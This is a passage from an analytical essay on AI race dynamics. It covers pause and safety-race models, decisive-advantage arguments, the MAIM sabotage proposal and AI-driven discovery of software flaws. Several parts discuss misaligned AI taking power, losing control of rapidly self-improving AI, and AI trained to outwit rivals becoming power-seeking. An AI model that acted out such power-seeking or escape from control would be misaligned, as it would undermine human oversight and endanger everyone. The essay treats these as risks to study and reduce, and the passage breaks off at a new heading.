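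In the last row, leading does not stop the rival from deploying too. Premise 4 fails, as it did in the simpler games, because one's own AI adds to the danger instead of replacing the rival's AI.

### When stopping ends the danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two companies that each improve a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Developing the more advanced of the two technologies creates a hazard, a yearly rate at which a disaster may strike and end both companies' profits. The hazard disappears once both companies have stopped.

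Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles annually. Both companies stop when the hazard reaches 10 per cent, after 3.3 years. If the hazard starts at 2 per cent, they stop a year earlier.

The companies can stop because each sees immediately what the other does. A company that stops at this point knows that its rival will stop too, because continuing alone would gain the rival 10 per cent a year but expose it to a hazard of more than 10 per cent. Each company is therefore comparing further progress with a world in which nobody goes further, so the danger of going further counts against continuing.

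Because they are competing, the two companies still go too far. If a year of a rival's progress costs a company 5 per cent of its profits, the two together gain only 5 per cent a year. Together, they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 5 per cent, which would reduce the total chance of disaster from 12 to 6 per cent.

Stopping is harder when a company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped and the rival might be of a kind that never stops. Suppose the hazard is a constant 12 per cent a year, future profits lose value at 6 per cent a year, and a company takes a year on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that both companies race until disaster strikes if each thinks there is less than a 33 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If the hazard is 24 per cent, this threshold falls to 11 per cent. As in the example of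 the rival who might wait, companies need less trust in each other to stop when the danger is greater.

All this changes if the hazard persists after the companies stop. In a variant that Fudenberg and Koh describe in their conclusion, a company stops only when the growth of its profits is no more than

(yearly increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard)

The discount rate is the rate at which future profits lose value. Suppose the discount rate and the hazard are both 5 per cent, and another year of development would add 2 percentage points to the hazard. The fraction is 2/10, or 20 per cent, so a company whose profits grow by 10 per cent a year stops. If the hazard is already 25 per cent, the fraction is 2/30, or about 7 per cent, and the same company carries on because it has less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this effect "nothing left to lose". A hazard that is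 high but no longer growing would not stop the race.

Halting AI development would probably remove some of its dangers and leave others in place. If the main risk is that some future model will escape its developers' control, a halt removes most of that risk. But companies may see less point in stopping if dangerous models are already in wide use or criminals have copied them, because that danger would remain.

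### When safety research can catch up

A pause can also give safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances steadily. The danger exists only while the most advanced AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a pause reduces it gradually. The companies can race, or they can "pace", meaning that the leader advances no faster than safety research.

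Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of it. Starting from a tie, with AI and safety research level, the outcome depends on the hazard:

- Below 5 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
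- Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, because a company would give up less by waiting for the research.

Above the upper threshold, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's restraint alone keeps everyone safe until the rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, holding back never makes anyone safer, because the rival is ready to deploy at the same moment.

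But the leader has to slow down early. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader does better to keep racing, because the wait would be long and the danger would continue for most of it. When the danger is between the two thresholds, pacing also breaks down if companies can hide new models from each other for too long, but above the upper threshold it holds however long they can hide them. The companies in this model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered other people's losses.

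### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

The economist Li Gan tries to quantify such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Gan follows them through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the duration and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

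For each company, another month of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the hazard by enough. If a single rule set the same pace for all three, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would make up for the delay in profits. A racing company needs a larger reduction for two reasons. It ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause its rivals, which adds 0.5 points, and it hopes to win commercial leadership by finishing first, which adds 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

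| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3 points | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Each counts its rivals' losses too | 2.75 points | 3.1 per cent | 37 months | 33 per cent |
| Finishing first wins no prize | 0.75 points | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
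| A common rule sets the pace | 0.25 points | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

How much of the danger the prize seems to explain depends on whether companies already count their rivals' losses. Removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between a 75 and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe if they don't, but only the last 39 per cent if they do. For a race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, Gan's figures are 69 and 20 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. Gan chose the value that makes companies put half of their computing power into research, so the prize's large share partly results from that choice. The long takeoff periods also rely on computing power doubling every six months while research nearly stops.

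In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces the danger, contrary to the claim that it would achieve nothing. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is a large reduction, though only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, however, the cautious company's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to about 1 per cent, and it does worse overall than if it had kept racing.

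### Warning shots

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable AI accident, will not slow the race, although some people hope it will. Tan's examples are a trading program that causes a financial crash, a power-grid program that cuts off hospitals, and a new pathogen that someone makes with the help of AI. Tan argues that such an accident raises everyone's estimate of *D*, which cancels, and that it may even speed up the race if both sides think they are the more careful one. Tan thinks it would help only if it were bad enough to bring about new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for unsafe deployment or sharing the prize.

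This prediction concerns how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident may also change how likely people think one is, and in Tan's model that does matter, because an AI that fails brings its owner no prize. If the chance of catastrophe in the original example rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the advantage of leading over following would fall from 12 to 6. Deterrence would still be weak, since the advantage would disappear only at 80 per cent.

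Gan's model implies a much stronger effect. Danger deters the companies in this model because each one's own AI adds to it. In the version with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a weaker rivalry is enough to keep the companies racing. If those companies came to believe that the chance was 75 per cent, and nothing else changed, Gan's formulas imply that they would cut their research from 50 per cent of their computing power to between 0.7 and 3 per cent, and that the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to between three and four years.

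In the example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an accident that raised estimates of the hazard from 4 to 7 per cent a year would make mutual restraint possible, but the companies would still have to agree to it. An estimate of 12 per cent would give a leader reason to slow down alone, provided AI was not yet too far ahead of safety research. In *Racing to Ruin*, an accident would shorten the race if it showed that further development is more dangerous than people thought. The race could last longer if the accident showed instead that existing systems are a severe and permanent danger.

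A first, mild test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents were involved in several non-fatal incidents. In September the heads of several leading companies spoke in favour of slowing down. The incidents may have contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already said in January that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh).

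The safety accord of 29 September commits six AI and chip companies to internal controls and independent audits, but it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. If it led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies would offset part of this benefit by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

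The accord fits Tan's prediction, but the offers to slow down do not fit the model behind that prediction, because in the model neither side can offer to wait on condition that the other waits too. A few months is also a short time to judge from, and the incidents were much milder than the accidents Tan had in mind. So far, though, the companies have not changed what any of them would gain by getting ahead.

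## Decisive advantage and the attempts to prevent it

In most of the games so far, one side wins permanently. Real technological leads have rarely been permanent. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. The Lowy Institute article on the "suicide region" calls the period when only one side has a technology the "monopolist interval", and treats that interval as close to infinite for AGI.

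Premise 2 requires only a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, and the lead has to last long enough for its holder to use it. The American nuclear monopoly met neither condition. A year after Hiroshima, the United States had only about ten bombs, and it never tried to disarm the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended.

### Bostrom's argument

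The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the premise its best-known defence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, called the takeoff, with the lag between the leading project and its closest competitor. In past technology races, that lag was typically between a few months and a few years.

If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader will almost certainly finish it before any competitor starts, even one only weeks behind. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to dominate. If it lasts months or years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

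On this argument, a small lead can be enough for a decisive advantage if the takeoff is shorter than the lead. The best Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months, so a competitor seven months behind would start its takeoff long before the leader had finished. The competitor might still be in serious trouble, because a seven-month lag would mean a much bigger gap in ability during a takeoff than it does now.

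### AI that speeds up AI research

A takeoff could be short if AI did the research that improves AI. The best public evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

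The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which also reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. The estimate relies on tests with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

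Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. A year later it will be 19 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If its pace were instead multiplied by 1.3, METR's low figure, it would be about 11 months ahead, and with METR's high figure of 3, it would be 31 months ahead. If the leader doubles its pace and the rival adopts the same methods seven months later, the gap stops growing at 14 months of progress at the old pace.

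In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition under which the acceleration feeds on itself. It depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before (13 per cent less if *r* is 1.25). If *r* is below 1, each takes longer (19 per cent longer if *r* is 0.8).

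*r* cannot be inferred from METR's estimate, because people still direct Anthropic's research and the company's computing power is still growing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

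Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, explained that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, part of the company's lead consists of ideas that a spy or a departing employee could take to a competitor.

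### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without a military breakthrough, because its economy grows much faster than others. Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, thought this realistic if AI made economic growth accelerate. A lead of a few months hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, but if economies double every few weeks, the leader will be many times larger than a rival following the same path a few months behind.

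The table shows what happens to a country that starts with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, and has a seven-month lead over everyone else.

| Time in which the economy doubles | Growth during the seven months | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 per cent a year) | 1.02 times | 25 per cent |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 33 per cent |
| 3 months | 5 times | 63 per cent |
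| 1 month | 128 times | 98 per cent |

No large economy has ever doubled in a year, let alone a month. For one to do so, AI would have to run factories, mines and power stations as well as offices, and robots would have to build more robots. Other countries would also have to stay seven months behind, without buying the new machines or copying them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a leader could pull away like this. They expect the gains from gradual progress to spread across borders, and point out that losing states would see defeat coming in time to interfere.

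Wealth alone would not be decisive. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. A country that had outgrown its rivals would still have to turn its wealth into a way to defeat nuclear retaliation.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power that wants to disarm another must find and destroy nearly all the other's weapons before they can be launched, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot them down in flight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

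Success would require destroying or intercepting nearly every weapon. China has about six missile submarines. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 74 per cent chance of destroying all six. If an attack and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, about six would still arrive. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States is unwilling to risk even one major city in a war with China that it might otherwise win.

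The chances might not be independent, because one breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose all of them at once. One countermeasure could also hide them all again. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

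The lead would also have to last long enough to produce the equipment. Software might find a submarine in sensor data within seconds, but the leading side would first have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and keep them working. That would probably take years, during which the rival could build decoys and more launchers. A cyberattack on the rival's chain of command would need a much shorter lead, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery. If the first attempt failed, the rival could retaliate against the attacker's cities.

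Faster AI research is the most plausible of the three routes today, but by itself it gives a country only better AI. The military route could be decisive but would take the longest. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing if AI can also greatly speed up manufacturing or find a way to disarm a nuclear power with software alone. Neither has happened, though nobody can rule out that a superintelligence could do either.

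### How a follower could keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage depends on the size of the gap. If AI capability rose through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, the leader has to get many steps ahead before its rival catches up.

Catching up is often easier than leading because the follower knows which approaches worked and can train its model on the answers of the leader's model. If adding computing power and data brings diminishing improvements, the leader must also spend more on each step than on the last. Better and more efficient algorithms could shift the advantage to the leader, particularly if advanced AI discovers them and the leader keeps them secret.

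The follower can also steal the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it. Security researchers rate AI companies' defences on a scale from 1 to 5. A company at level 5 could withstand a leading state's most determined operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level 2 or 3, and think reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. The Manhattan Project had armed guards and censored mail, but Soviet spies still obtained its designs, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one.

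Stealing a model is a better way to stay close behind the leader than to catch up. The thief would get the model as it was on the day of the theft, and during a fast takeoff, a month-old copy might already be badly out of date. A country with few chips could also run far fewer copies than the leader.

Slow adoption gives followers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that armies were slow to turn earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, into military dominance. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

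Even a very fast takeoff might leave no country with a decisive advantage. A country has to keep control of its AI to benefit from it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that control is hardest to keep when each generation of AI rapidly builds the next. Rapid progress may therefore put the leading country further ahead of its rivals while making it more likely to lose control of its AI.

### The case against racing to AGI

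Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise these doubts about decisive advantage as part of a longer argument against the view that a government should try above all to reach AGI before its rivals. They say this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first grant these assumptions and argue that racing is still more dangerous than its advocates believe.

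They list five catastrophes that a race makes more likely:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- People who control an obedient AI use it to seize power.
- A rival starts a war to prevent defeat.
- A series of smaller shocks wears society down until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

Better technical methods for making AI do what its developers intend would directly prevent only the first of the five catastrophes, misaligned AI. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. Eliminating misaligned AI would lower that only to 19 per cent.

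The remaining dangers require laws, treaties and new institutions, which AI can't speed up the way it can speed up research. A legislature needs time to debate, and voters need to know what is going on, but a country in a race has reason to keep its work secret.

Racing also undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a model is becoming too dangerous, and these are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

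They sum up the argument in four versions of the same game.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they criticise | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than it seems | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. This is true only of strict dominance, because building is still never worse than restraint in that row and is better if the rival builds. A cautious government would therefore still build unless it was certain that its rival would not.

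Only the last row is a stag hunt. With those payoffs, and assuming one's own choice does not affect the rival's, restraint is better if the chance that the rival builds is below two thirds. This result comes from raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperating countries could share safety research, agree on common rules and trust each other more. Someone who thinks such cooperation is impossible would accept the third row's payoffs instead and keep building.

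The third row may also overstate the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning but leave S, the payoff for restraining alone, at 0. If the winner can't dominate the loser, losing must be less bad too. Raising S above 1 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival who builds, and premise 4 would fail along with premise 2.

### What a losing rival can do

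A country that expects to lose can try to wreck its rival's project, an option that the two-by-two game leaves out. In the weapon example at the beginning, a state that builds alone gets 2, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Suppose the other state might respond with an attack that reduces the builder's payoff by 10. If the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent, building alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

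A more decisive advantage gives the other state more to lose and a stronger reason to prevent that advantage by force, which makes its threat more believable. Suppose the state values being dominated at −100 and expects the leader to succeed with a probability of 80 per cent. Attacking would lower this probability to 30 per cent but inflict a loss of 20 on the attacker. Waiting is worth −80 and attacking −50, so the state attacks. If it valued coming second at only −20, waiting would be worth −16 and attacking −26, so it would leave the leader alone.

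Katzke and Futerman use this connection to argue that the assumptions behind the defensive case for racing make the race disastrous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Anyone who urges the United States to race for defensive reasons has to assume both.

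They start with war. China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only in one of three cases:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race against them.
- It keeps the project secret. But the project would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.
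- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is very close, and there is no time for caution.

Better security makes the problem worse in one respect. The United States can't gain a lasting lead if China can steal the technology, but if theft is impossible, an attack may be China's only way to avoid defeat.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that an AI able to overpower every army would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. They add that it would probably have improved so fast that methods for controlling earlier versions no longer worked.

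If the project did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country as well as others. Elections, courts and a free press work only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect. Supporters hope the American constitution would restrain the winners, but Katzke and Futerman think a secret project built in haste would be a poor way to test that.

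Their argument against racing applies only to a race for a decisive advantage, not to general competition in AI. A defender of racing cannot answer it by saying that such an advantage is merely possible, because a lower chance of one weakens the case for racing as well as the reasons to fear a race.

The conclusion that mutual restraint is stable depends on how bad the race is compared with losing it. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for mutual building and 0 for restraining alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to build. If restraining alone were worth −7, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. They also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, so their optimism about trust holds only if a race is almost as bad.

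The historical evidence for the prediction of war is mixed. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, but President Johnson decided against it. States have never bombed a nuclear-armed power's weapons laboratories to stop it from getting ahead, though they have also never faced a rival that they expected to make their own nuclear weapons useless.

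### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to turn this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively pursues sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

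The sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying for a decisive advantage. States could rely on each other's fear of losing instead of having to trust each other's promises. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and with continued economic and military competition.

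One difficulty is knowing when to strike. No particular training run marks the point at which AI becomes decisive, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr predicts that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40 per cent.

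Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If one side reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might be able to prevent the attack.

A defender of MAIM could reply that a state need not destroy hundreds of buildings if it can ruin a training run with a hidden error. Such sabotage has worked before, but only temporarily. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may help companies find the flaws that saboteurs would exploit. If covert methods stopped working, states would be left with only missiles, and deterrence would become much more dangerous.

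Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM could stop progress permanently. Researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing power, so the large data centres that make good targets may eventually become unnecessary. States might also train their AI to defeat and outwit rivals, which could make it more inclined to seek power for itself. Still, they do not reject MAIM outright, because an unrestrained race also carries a risk of nuclear war, and a few years of delay could give safety research and diplomacy more time.

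Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM is meant to prevent a sudden leap that probably won't happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow progress in others. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects instead of threatening them, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over either winning the race or slowing it.

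METR's findings are compatible with either forecast, because doubling the pace of progress over a year is not itself a sudden leap but could be the start of one. Mazarr concedes that a government expecting a sudden leap might attack even if his own forecast is right.

### When sabotage becomes routine

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare. The basic model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND (Root, 2026), is a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but unlike in MAIM, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

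For example, suppose two economies would each grow by 5 per cent if left alone, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 percentage point and the victim's by 3 (the numbers are invented). A government that cares only about its own growth would not sabotage its rival. But if it minds each point of its rival's growth more than a third as much as it values a point of its own, it will prefer sabotage whatever the rival does. If both governments feel this way, they sabotage each other and both economies grow by 1 per cent.

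Governments worry more about a rival's growth when they fear it could one day give the rival a decisive advantage and the means of conquest. This fear can lead them to sabotage AI projects long before anyone is close to superintelligence, including projects that never aimed at domination. The victim may be unable to tell whether its ambitions provoked the attack or the attack would have come anyway, so it doesn't learn how to avoid another.

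Root then adds AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though it often helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by letting them punish each other for cheating. Prospects improve only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could give the two governments reason to cooperate in keeping AGI from spreading, even without trusting each other.

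## Using advanced AI to defend software

Premise 3 is that only comparable AI can defend against advanced AI. Software is the best place to test this premise, because attackers and defenders already use AI there and researchers can count some of the results.

### The contest over a single flaw

The contest over a software flaw has four steps. Somebody discovers a mistake in a program. Somebody works out an exploit, a way to use the mistake to do harm, such as reading passwords or taking over the computer. The program's developers write a patch, which corrects the mistake. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. A flaw the developers don't yet know about is called a "zero-day", because they have had no days to fix it.

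An attacker needs only the first two steps, and one good flaw may be enough. Defenders have to find, patch and install a fix for every serious flaw. Researchers who find a flaw first normally tell the developers in private and wait up to 90 days before publishing the details. But once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't updated yet.

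AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws and write exploits faster. It can also draft patches, but developers still have to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. The owners of millions of computers then have to install the patches, and some have lost track of machines they own. The workload is growing quickly. According to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, the main American database listed more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, against about 4,000 a month in 2025.

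### When more effort helps the defender

If both sides get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. In their model a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is

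*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws in a piece of software, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held front until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

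The model assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. The last two columns below drop that assumption, so the attacker can use flaws that the defender has found but not fixed. The program has 10 flaws, and both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all its finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
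| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and does worse as both find more. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides' tools improve. The defender's long-run advantage therefore depends on both the share of flaws it finds and the share of those it fixes.

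Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favour the defender. But defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and AI now writes a great deal of new code.

### Claude Mythos and the queue for patches

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but through a programme called Project Glasswing it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

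After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws.

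The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge. The Firefox comparison is indeed loose, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The British government's AI Security Institute, a more independent source, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

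Open-source developers could not patch flaws as fast as the model found them. By late May, Anthropic had told them about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Each patch took two weeks on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to slow down. The backlog of flaws of every severity has grown since.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
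| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). Many of the later reports were recent, which partly explains the low share of flaws patched. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from the May list, about 61 per cent of that list still had no known patch more than five months later. Some developers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true unpatched share is probably somewhat lower.

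The security company VulnCheck is harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 are marked as fixed. Some reports also waste developers' time. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

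Companies that own their code are much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed the ones it found, and Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Such companies may be near the first column of the table above, while much open-source software is in or below the last.

Attackers have made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck links 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may never have been worth exploiting.

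### GPT-6 Astra

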